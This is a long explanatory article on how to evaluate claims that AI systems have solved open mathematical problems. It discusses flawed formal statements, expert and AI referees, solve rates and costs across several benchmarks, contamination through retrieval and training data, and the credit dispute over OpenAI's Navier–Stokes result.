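Buzzard gives an example of the opposite mistake, a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. It is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This kind of error does less harm when the task is to prove the statement, since no valid proof exists. But if the test also accepts disproofs, a system could get credit for disproving Fermat's Last Theorem just by setting the variables to zero.

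A Lean expert can read these short statements in about a minute, but others are much longer. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 crucial lines, including definitions of the sporadic groups, such as M23. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He considers the proof the strongest evidence that they are right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

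Sometimes the formal statement is sound but differs from the theorem in the paper. OpenAI supplied Lean code for 290 of the theorems it released in October, and by Buzzard's count, the code in about 38 cases does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more, but anyone who counted every result with Lean code as a checked solution would have been wrong about roughly one in eight.

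A Lean proof may also use a different argument from the written proof. Torres cites work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that this happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but a reader who wants to rely on the written argument has to check it separately.

### First Proof and expert referees

Expert referees don't need a formal statement, and they can assess things that Lean doesn't check, such as whether a proof is clear and credits earlier work. First Proof, run by a group of mathematicians, uses such referees to test AI systems on unpublished problems. Mathematicians have already solved these problems, so they are not open in the strict sense.

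Harvey credited OpenAI with solving five of the ten problems in the first batch. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said they had learned from the round "how difficult it can be to check the correctness of the results". An AI's crucial mistake can lie deep inside a tedious calculation. The organisers planned to hire anonymous reviewers for the second batch.

For the third batch, five AI systems each had 24 hours in early October 2026 to work on ten new problems without human help. Each problem had a known solution of at most 12 pages. Thirty reviewers then met at Carnegie Mellon University for two days to grade the solutions without knowing which system had produced them. According to First Proof (2026), the results included the following:

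| System | Second batch: correct | Second batch: cost | Third batch: correct | Third batch: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, a harness around OpenAI's model | 7 of 10 | $3,200 | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |
| OpenAI's model alone (GPT-6 Astra in the third batch) | 5 of 10 | $117 | 7 of 10 | $36 |
| System built on Kimi K3, a freely downloadable model | not tested | – | 0 of 10 | about $2,000 |

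ProofCouncil therefore cost about $210 per correct answer in the third batch, and GPT-6 Astra alone cost about $5. The reviewers' time probably cost more than either. Thirty people worked for two days to review at most fifty solutions from five systems, which is more than one person-day per solution. The improvement between batches is encouraging, but each batch had only ten problems, and the problems were different each time, so a gain of two could partly reflect easier questions.

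The third batch also introduced penalties for wrong answers. Without them, a system loses nothing by submitting a doubtful proof, but reviewers still have to spend time checking it. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, submitting a proof makes sense only when it is more likely right than wrong. The system built on Kimi K3 did badly under this rule because every solution it submitted contained major errors.

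Correct proofs did not always meet the standards of a journal. Reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for writing quality. First Proof accepts donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also supplied systems for the test. Grading anonymous solutions and publishing the complete record make favouritism harder.

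Experts can also miss errors. Andrew Granville told Live Science that some famous papers are wrong because of small problems with language. The best-known missed error was in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which he presented in 1993 after seven years of work. A referee's request for an explanation exposed a serious gap, which took about a year to repair.

### AI models as judges

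AI models are much cheaper than referees and can judge questions in any field. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) used them both to choose questions and to screen answers. They started with about three million unanswered questions from 80 sites on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. Simple rules, such as a minimum age of two years and a minimum number of votes, reduced these to 33,916. One model then tried to answer each question, and another judged whether the question was clear, hard, answerable in principle and objective. That left 7,685, from which human reviewers picked 500. The 500 range from mathematics to science fiction, where the task may be to identify a half-remembered novel.

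Nie and colleagues call their automatic judges validators, because the judges are better at ruling out wrong answers than at establishing right ones. A validator may look for factual and logical errors, or test whether the answer fits the question people asked. It judges each answer repeatedly and combines the verdicts, for example by requiring all of them to be favourable. The method relies on the assumption that models are better at judging answers to hard questions than at producing them. On 500 exam questions with known answers, accuracy at judging rose faster than accuracy at answering as models improved.

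The best model's answers passed the validator on 75 of the 500 questions (15%). People had begun to check those answers and found some correct ones, but the pass rate is not a solve rate. When correct answers are rare, most of the answers that even a fairly accurate validator passes are wrong. For example, if a model answers 10 of the 500 questions correctly, and the validator passes 8 of those answers along with a tenth of the 490 wrong ones, then 57 answers pass and only 8 of them are right.

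OpenProblemBench uses AI models to judge proposed solutions to 82 unsolved problems from the research literature, 46 in mathematics and 36 in physics. Seven AI systems each submitted one solution per problem, with up to 12 hours to work and no internet access. Four models then reviewed every submission separately, with instructions not to fill in missing steps. On average, the judges marked 14.0% of the problems as solved by GPT-6 Astra, the highest rate of the seven systems. The table shows how many of the 82 problems each judge marked as solved for the five systems with the highest averages.

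| System that wrote the solutions | Judge: GPT-5.6 Sol | Judge: Kimi K3 | Judge: GLM-5.3 | Judge: Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

All four judges ranked GPT-6 Astra first, so that part of the ranking looks fairly reliable. The counts of accepted solutions are much less reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted two of Qwen's solutions, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each accepted seven. GPT-5.6 Sol was also more generous to the two OpenAI models than any other judge, and harsher on the other three. The verdicts alone are not enough to show whether it favoured its own company's models or was better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

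Agreement between judges doesn't prove that a solution is correct either, because models may miss the same errors. Li and colleagues found a related problem within the solutions, where some of the models' checks of their own work contained the same mathematical error as the argument.

Models may be more useful when they look for specific errors. On the day that Alpöge announced his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. According to Torres, about eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models. A specific objection is easier for a person to check than a verdict of "solved" because it concerns a particular step rather than the whole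 proof.

A proved solve rate is a minimum, because every solution it counts is correct, but a judged rate may be too high or too low. The 14.0% for GPT-6 Astra is an average of four verdicts that range from 11.0% to 18.3%, and the true figure could lie outside that range. Experts could read the 15 solutions that GPT-5.6 Sol accepted, less than a fifth of the total, to find out how many are correct. They would also have to read some of the rejected solutions to find any that the judges were wrong to reject.

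## Counting the failures as well as the successes

A solve rate is the number of problems solved divided by the number attempted, and most news about AI and open problems reports only the first number. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results on problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls them "a selection of ten results". Even if all ten are correct, they don't show how good the model was at solving such problems. Its solve rate would be 100% if it attempted only those ten, but 2% if they were its only successes in 500 attempts.

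OpenAI put the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi). That reads like a total for all ten problems, but Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, took it as a limit for each one. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent the money on without solving them.

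theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a social network for mathematicians, quoted a blog post's claim that OpenAI had tried "something like 500 problems". If that is right and each attempt cost $2,000, OpenAI spent $100,000 per solution. If each cost $200, it spent $10,000. The claim is a rumour and therefore poor evidence, but the example shows how much the number of problems tried matters.

### Tao's objections

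Terence Tao raised the issue in a public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), the essay based on that lecture, restates the claim that AI can do research mathematics as a sentence in which each "some" is a blank to fill in: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some tasks in some fields with some success rate. Two people can disagree about whether "AI can do research mathematics" just because they have filled in the blanks differently.

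There is a lot of evidence about the claim, but Tao complains that researchers gathered little of it under controlled conditions. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) had already quoted him on "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Adamczewski and Bloom sort his objections into four and add the last one on this list:

1. Companies announce successes and not failures, so nobody else can work out a solve rate.
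2. They often don't disclose the number of attempts or the computing power used.
3. Mathematicians may have guided the model, through prompts that they have not published.
4. Part of the solution may already have been in the literature.
5. Different models attempt different problems, so nobody can tell which model is better, or when models first became able to solve problems of a given kind.

A tester can deal with most of these by choosing the problems in advance, giving every model the same budget and no human help, and publishing all the results.

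### FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch AI released such a test, FrontierMath Erdős, on 1 September 2026. Thomas Bloom chose its problems from the 652 on his website that were still open. He had criticised using the whole website as a benchmark, because many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. For the new test, he picked problems whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), he estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August.

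The 68 conjectures in the test come from 65 problems. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem, for example, asks for the fewest colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so the test includes a separate conjecture for each. Bloom tried to avoid problems where one solution would immediately give another. But seven of them concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers where no two pairs have the same sum, and he admits that a single insight might settle all seven, though this would surprise him.

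A model has to prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean. The test can therefore include general statements as well as problems that ask for a specific object, and it can include conjectures that turn out to be false. Fifty of the formal statements come from Formal Conjectures, a library of open problems in Lean that Google DeepMind maintains. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. A program called Comparator confirms that the submitted theorem is identical to the trusted statement and rechecks the proof from scratch.

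The drawback is that a model may find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the disproof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had added to Lean's library. FrontierMath Erdős scores therefore probably understate models' mathematical ability.

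Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Epoch AI tested five models at launch. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures (3%). Two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and versions 5 and 5.1 of Anthropic's Claude Fable solved none.

One of the two, problem 74, is about infinite networks in which every finite part is nearly two-colourable, meaning that after a few links are removed, its points can be coloured with two colours so that no linked points match. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours, however strict the limit on removed links. Astra disproved this by showing that three colours always suffice if the limit is strict enough. The other, problem 126, concerns the primes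 that divide the sums of pairs from a set of whole numbers. Astra proved that as the set grows, the number of such primes must grow faster than the logarithm of the set's size.

OpenAI had not published Astra's prices when Epoch AI ran the test, so the harness used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. As a result, the attempts that hit the spending limit actually cost $545 to $572 each. With the extra spending, Astra also disproved problem 1, which dates from 1931 and is probably the oldest Erdős problem that was still open. Adamczewski and Bloom did not count that solution because its $405 cost was over the limit. Including it would have raised Astra's score to 4%.

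Epoch AI then made more attempts with the same model, often with larger budgets. The table covers every attempt, including those in the benchmark run.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

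Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures and solved none of them.

The cost of a successful attempt understates the cost of a solution because it leaves out the failed attempts. In the benchmark run, the two successes cost $218 and $247, but the 66 failures cost $300 each. This brings the total to $20,265, or about $10,100 per solution, which is more than forty times the cost of a successful attempt. Across all the attempts, Epoch AI used over $220,000 of computing to solve five problems, or at least $44,000 for each. Larger budgets produced more solutions, but each one cost more on average.

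By 29 October, less than two months after launch, 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions, many of them in OpenAI's October release. Bloom had chosen the conjectures for their difficulty. Nobody knows how many attempts people and companies made or what they spent, so these figures don't give a solve rate.

### What two solutions out of 68 can show

A score of 2 out of 68 is an estimate of something more general, the share of similar problems that the model would solve. Call this share *p*. If each problem is an independent trial, the chance of solving at most two is

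(1 − *p*)⁶⁸ + 68*p*(1 − *p*)⁶⁷ + 2278*p*²(1 − *p*)⁶⁶

where 2278 is the number of ways to pick two problems from 68. If *p* were 10.2%, this chance would be only 2.5%. At the other end, if *p* were 0.36%, the chance of solving two or more would be 2.5%. The values in between form the 95% confidence interval, from about 0.4% to 10%.

A model with a true success rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)⁶⁸ chance of solving none of the 68 problems. That chance falls to 2.5% when *p* is 5.3%, so the interval for a model that solved nothing runs from 0 to about 5%. This interval overlaps a great deal with Astra's. A model with the same true rate as Astra, 2 in 68, would still solve nothing about 13% of the time.

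Epoch AI's chart shows error bars of one standard error, which is about two percentage points for Astra. For a model with no solutions, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which makes the least informative score look the most certain. The interval from 0 to 5% describes that score much better.

The five models may differ in ability even though their intervals overlap, but a direct comparison isn't conclusive either. If all five were equally able and chance decided which one solved each of the two problems, the same model would solve both one time in five. The evidence would be stronger if someone had named Astra in advance, perhaps because it was the newest, since any particular model would solve both only one time in 25.

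Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, each time for less than $300, so it would probably solve them again if Epoch AI repeated the test. The choice of problems is a bigger source of uncertainty. If Bloom had left those two out, Astra would have scored zero, and a different list of equally hard problems might have included six that it could solve, or none.

It's fair to conclude that Astra can solve some problems of this kind without help, and that it did better than the others on this list. How much better it is in general is very uncertain, and the test gives no basis for ranking the other four. For a difference between two models tested on the same problems to be significant at the usual 5% level, one would need to solve at least six problems that the other missed, and miss none that the other solved. At a 3% solve rate, that would take about 200 problems, which would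 cost up to $60,000 per model at $300 each.

### OpenAI's 372 results

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 was much larger, and this time the company reported how many problems it had tried. It had given an internal model about 4,000 problems and released 722 papers on 372 of them. OpenAI said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

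The most famous was the 199-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI said this proof did not come from its standard procedure. Another paper is about Hilbert's tenth problem. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The paper concludes that the same is true of solutions in fractions.

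Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and claimed special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs came with 42%. The solve rate depends on which of these results count:

| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

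With 4,000 problems, the 95% interval around 9.3% extends less than one percentage point either way. The definition of success affects the rate far more than this sampling error does. All three rates also lie within Astra's interval on FrontierMath Erdős, so we can't tell from the percentages alone whether the internal model was better than Astra or just had easier problems. The 290 Lean files that Buzzard examined are a separate count, of theorems rather than problems, and OpenAI had promised to add more formal proofs after the release.

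By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics. The withdrawals amount to less than 1% of the problems, but the error rate could be higher, because mathematicians had had only four days to read 722 papers. An error in one paper could also invalidate another. The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem depends on two other results in the same release, which nobody had confirmed by then, so a mistake in either would remove at least two results from the count.

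OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that a result took, on average, about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, one of the company's paid services. Leech and colleagues convert this, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000, but this again covers only the successful attempts. If each of the 4,000 problems used the same amount, the whole run cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or between $1,700 and $17,000 per full solution. The true figure may well be higher, since failed attempts often run longer than successful ones, as they did in Epoch AI's test.

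OpenAI disclosed more than it had in August. It published the number of problems, an estimate of computing costs, and rules for revising and citing the papers, and it consulted an advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. However, it released prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs. Leech and colleagues object to calling these summaries "reasoning traces" because they are compressed and not full records.

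The sharpest criticism was about access to the model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the advisory group had asked companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models. OpenAI declined, saying that testing its internal models helps it develop better research tools faster. Outsiders therefore could not repeat the run to check the solve rate. They can check the 372 successes, but they have to take OpenAI's word for the roughly 3,600 failures.

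Even a reliable solve rate is hard to interpret without the list of problems it covers. Leech and colleagues compare the October rate with one of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The model is unlikely to have become five times worse, so the difference probably comes mainly from the choice of problems or from what counted as solved.

### DeepMind's search and the price of a solution

Google DeepMind's results for AlphaProof Nexus, a system that searches for proofs in Lean, are a useful comparison because they include the problems it failed to solve. DeepMind ran it on all 353 statements of Erdős problems then in Formal Conjectures, and it settled nine, or 2.5%.

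The nine statements belong to seven problems, of which Adamczewski and Bloom regard four as unambiguously solved. In one of the other three, the outcome depends on what Erdős meant by "density". In another, the system settled two of the three parts, and in the last it proved only a variant. The same run could therefore be reported as nine, seven or four solutions.

backlist's *AI-driven formal proof search for open Erdős problems*, an entry on a site that collects links, gives the cost as "only a few hundred dollars" per problem. Suppose that this means $300 for every statement attempted. The search then cost about $106,000, which is $11,800 for each statement settled and $26,500 for each unambiguously solved problem. If it means $300 for each success, the total could be higher or lower, depending on how long the system worked on the rest. On the first reading, the price per statement is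 close to the $10,100 that Epoch AI's test implies, although Bloom chose harder problems.

*LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that graders assessed 200 candidate solutions to Erdős problems from an earlier DeepMind search, and only 13 (6.5%) were "meaningfully correct". Counting every candidate as a success before it was checked would have overstated the total by a factor of about fifteen.

In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) report a later search in a way that avoids some of these problems. Their harness, also called h1, gives a model efficient access to Lean and keeps it working until it succeeds or reaches a spending limit. They ran it with GPT-5.6 Sol on 236 open targets from Formal Conjectures and settled eight, or 3.4%. This is compatible with the same model's earlier score of zero on FrontierMath Erdős, because the 95% interval for 8 out of 236 is about 1.5% to 6.5%, which overlaps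 the 0 to 5% interval for a score of zero. The two lists and harnesses were also different.

Moalla and colleagues include the problems that the system, h1, failed to solve in their average cost. They list separately the cases in which h1 exposed a faulty formal statement. In one, h1 disproved a version of the Poincaré conjecture in a few lines because the statement lacked a necessary condition. Counting that as a solution would have implied that the conjecture was false, although Perelman had already proved it.

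### What a report of a solved problem should state

A reader can judge an announcement much better if it answers these questions:

- How many problems did the system attempt, who chose them, and did they choose before seeing any results?
- How many times did it attempt each one?
- Which model and harness did it use, and what were the limits on time and money?
- How much did all the attempts cost, including the failures?
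- Did it solve the whole problem, a special case or a variant?
- Who or what checked the solution, and who compared any formal statement with the original problem?
- What did people contribute, including the prompts?
- Who searched for earlier solutions, and what did they find?
- Which results has anyone since corrected or withdrawn?

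## Separating the model's work from earlier research, human help and computing power

A correct solution to an open problem doesn't show how much of the work the model did. The main idea may come from a published paper or a person's prompt, and the run may have needed more computing power than most people can afford. Anyone who wants to assign credit can take four steps:

1. Search the literature for the solution, for results that imply it, and for earlier uses of its method.
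2. Establish who chose the problem and the approach, and what people told the model during the work.
3. Record the computing power used, including the failed attempts.
4. Ask which steps are left that nobody had published and nobody had suggested to the model.

The literature search comes first because, if an old paper contains the whole solution, the prompts and computing power used hardly matter.

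### Problems that were open only on a list

On Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems, "open" means little more than that someone qualified has searched online for a published solution and not found one. The ten Erdős problems that OpenAI announced as solved in October 2025 all had published solutions already. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains that GPT-5 had found these solutions. Finding them was useful because mathematicians had been spending time on problems that others had already solved, but it is evidence of skill at searching rather than at proving theorems.

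Two months later Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini model, on all 700 problems then marked open. This was the search that yielded only 13 meaningfully correct answers out of 200. Aletheia's own checker had passed all 200, along with 12 that were too ambiguous to grade. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, explain what was wrong with the rest: 137 were fundamentally flawed, and 50 were correct answers to a misreading of the problem, or to a faulty statement of it, and were often trivial. The 13 fall into four groups:

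| What Aletheia did | Problems | Earlier published solution |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the whole problem | 2 | none found |
| Solved part of the problem | 3 | none found |
| Produced its own solution | 3 | found afterwards |
| Pointed to a solution in the literature | 5 | yes |

Eight of the 13 problems already had published solutions. A passing remark in a 1981 paper had answered problem 1089, though its authors apparently didn't realise they had settled one of Erdős's questions. Problem 397 was a variant of an exercise from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

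Searching for earlier solutions was the longest and hardest part of the project, harder than checking the proofs. As the search went on, the count of new solutions fell from nine to five, which Feng and colleagues treat as an upper limit. They think it very plausible that people had found these five too but hadn't thought them worth publishing. They judge that none of the five would make a research paper by itself.

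The three problems in the third row are the hardest to classify. The team read Aletheia's logs and found no sign that it had copied the published solutions, but the model could have learned them during training. Feng and colleagues call this risk "subconscious plagiarism". A Lean proof can't show whether this happened, because Lean checks only whether an argument is valid.

For the same reason, 13 out of 700 should not be read as a solve rate. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that the 13 include solutions found by searching, and that nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open. The survey also sorts the recorded AI contributions to Erdős problems by how much help the AI had. Only about a quarter involved minor human help and had no known comparable earlier work. About half were collaborations in which people played a significant part.

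### Retrieval and rediscovery

*OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) measures how much AI agents gain from looking things up. It collects problems that were open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved. Seven agents attempted 40 of these problems under three conditions: with no outside material, with material published before 6 January 2026, and with the live web. Each attempt lasted up to three hours and counted as a success only if it produced a Lean proof that two independent checkers accepted. The table shows the results when the harness told agents to continue whenever they stopped early.

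| Agent's model | No outside material | Older material only | Live web |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 3 | 24 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| GPT-6-luna | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Access to the solutions greatly increased the agents' success, while access to older papers made no consistent difference. Including the runs without reminders, agents with the live web produced 181 successful proofs, 167 of them after fetching a page that contained or discussed the solution. Erdős problem 152 is typical. Agents solved it in none of 28 attempts without the live web and in 11 of 14 with it. All 11 successes came after the agent opened the problem's page or its discussion thread, which links to a public Lean proof.

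Even the scores in the first column could be inflated, because OpenAI models had produced the key mathematics for 21 of the 40 solutions and a later OpenAI model might have learned one of them in training. Yao and colleagues therefore also report scores that exclude problems solved by a model's own family and problems whose solutions appeared before its training data ended. GPT-6.1-sol solved 4 of the remaining 15, so contamination of this kind does not explain its score.

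Low scores can also understate ability. Without reminders, the Claude and GPT agents typically gave up within about four minutes, and GPT-6.1-sol solved two problems instead of seven. The test also did not include the stronger GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable models. But 44 of the 53 successes without the live web were on three easy problems with short solutions that people had found first.

### From copying to recombining

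Contamination is a matter of degree. At one end, the model copies a solution in its context or training data. Less contaminated solutions follow almost immediately from a published theorem. For example, Aletheia's answer to problem 652 required the model to notice that a theorem applied, but little else. Further along, the necessary ideas are all in the literature but nobody has combined them, or a published strategy lacks one difficult step. At the other end, the solution needs a new concept.

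The early AI solutions to Erdős problems were mostly near the first end. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, Terence Tao compared the systems of that time to "a really clever student who has memorized everything for the test" without understanding it deeply.

Combining known methods can be real research, and mathematicians often do it. One of the ten results that OpenAI released together in the summer of 2026 was the existence of a non-sofic group. Roughly, a group is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can imitate it as closely as desired, and nobody had known whether every group was sofic. A crucial step in the proof relies on earlier work by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom, for which the model found the right setting. Thom (2026) writes in *On the existence of non-sofic groups* that he had always hoped this theory would have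 significant applications but had not found such a setting himself.

The best sign that a combination of known ideas was difficult to find is that specialists who knew those ideas had failed to find it. By this standard, the non-sofic group is much stronger evidence of AI capability than problem 1089, since there is no sign that anyone had tried to solve that problem.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

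All three kinds of help played a part in the most disputed AI result of 2026. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,  ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity of the fluid at each point, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force. The first equation is Newton's second law for a small piece of fluid, and the second is the condition that the fluid can't be compressed. The problem is to determine whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. The official statement has four versions. Versions A and B are that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, in infinite space and in a space that repeats periodically, respectively. Versions C and D are that blow-up can happen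 in each of these spaces under a smooth force.

OpenAI's system proved C and D. The difficulty is keeping the outside force smooth. It is easy to write down a flow that blows up and then use the equation to calculate the force that would produce it, but that force will normally become infinite too. In a valid solution, the other terms must grow without limit and still cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth. The flow in the proof is a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up as it shrinks, while its total energy remains finite. The proof doesn't show whether a fluid with no outside force can blow up.

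Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces OpenAI's strategy to the 2021 doctoral thesis of Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose adviser was Diego Córdoba. The two mathematicians add together infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution, to produce a solution that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, the zero-viscosity case of Navier–Stokes, but the combined force was not smooth. The missing step was to make it smooth. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes OpenAI's strategy as closely related to one that Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem description, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

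**Human help.** OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of the run. It began on 1 September, after OpenAI researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set a new internal model to work on all six open Millennium problems and some other problems. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

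The researchers made several choices that affected the outcome. They had separate groups of agents try to prove smoothness and blow-up. They also assigned easier problems, and nearly 100 agents solved one in about 50 hours, showing that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to others. They also switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through. The agents had a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean.

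Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI described this as "very little human input". He said that nobody on the team knew fluid dynamics at a research level, so they could not have contributed meaningfully to the mathematics. That may be true, but research also includes deciding which problem to pursue, when to give up on the others and which ideas to share. The rumour helped too, because it suggested that a Millennium problem was within reach.

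**Computing power.** The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. If all had run for the full 88 hours, their work would total about 100 years. Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion of the 300 billion output tokens spent on all the problems. Willison calculates that the total would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, though the internal model's real cost is unknown. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million, in line with Bubeck's estimate of several million dollars. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result from OpenAI's October release used very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, so Navier–Stokes used at least 6,500 times as many.

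Many attempts can make up for a low chance of success. If a single agent had one chance in 10,000 of finding a proof, at least one of 10,000 agents working independently would find one with probability 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%. These agents shared ideas, so the formula doesn't strictly apply, but their success is compatible with a model that would almost always fail alone. But computing power can't have been the whole explanation. Generating random text would never have produced a proof like this, even with billions of times as many tokens, so the agents must have been good at finding and recognising promising ideas.

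The run also doesn't give a solve rate of one in six for Millennium problems, because OpenAI cut short its work on the other five.

### The dispute over credit

About 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released closely related work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had extended the strategy of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa to prove that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. By Buckmaster's account, progress was slow for most of a year, even with several AI models, including OpenAI's. The pair had a Lean-checked proof by 22 August and wanted more time to make it readable, but they released it early after word of their progress reached OpenAI. They also had an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes.

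Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those drafts, and Scientific American reports that he accused the company of adopting the pair's method. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it became public. It said it was unlikely, but could not rule out, that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models.

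The two sides also disagree about what they said in private. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports both accounts. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author and threatened Buckmaster's own career. Bubeck says he was discussing who might rewrite OpenAI's own proof, and that it would have been inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of it. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career. No independent inquiry has tested either account. OpenAI recognises the pair's priority on the Euler result with a smooth force.

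The mathematical evidence doesn't settle the question about training data. Bubeck said that OpenAI's proofs differ significantly from the pair's, and that its Euler proof used entirely different means. But Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. Both groups could have taken that method from the published papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, so the similarity is weak evidence of copying. It would be much stronger evidence if OpenAI's proof shared a detail that appeared only in the pair's unpublished drafts. The dates don't rule out a leak through training, because OpenAI began training the new model on 28 August, six days after Lean had accepted the pair's proof. According to TNW, it would help to know which OpenAI products and plans the pair used and whether the company could train on that data, and to see the agents' logs.

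The pair had no proof of the full Navier–Stokes result, so even if their drafts had influenced the model, it apparently would still have had to find one. A leak would therefore reduce the model's share of the credit but not remove it.

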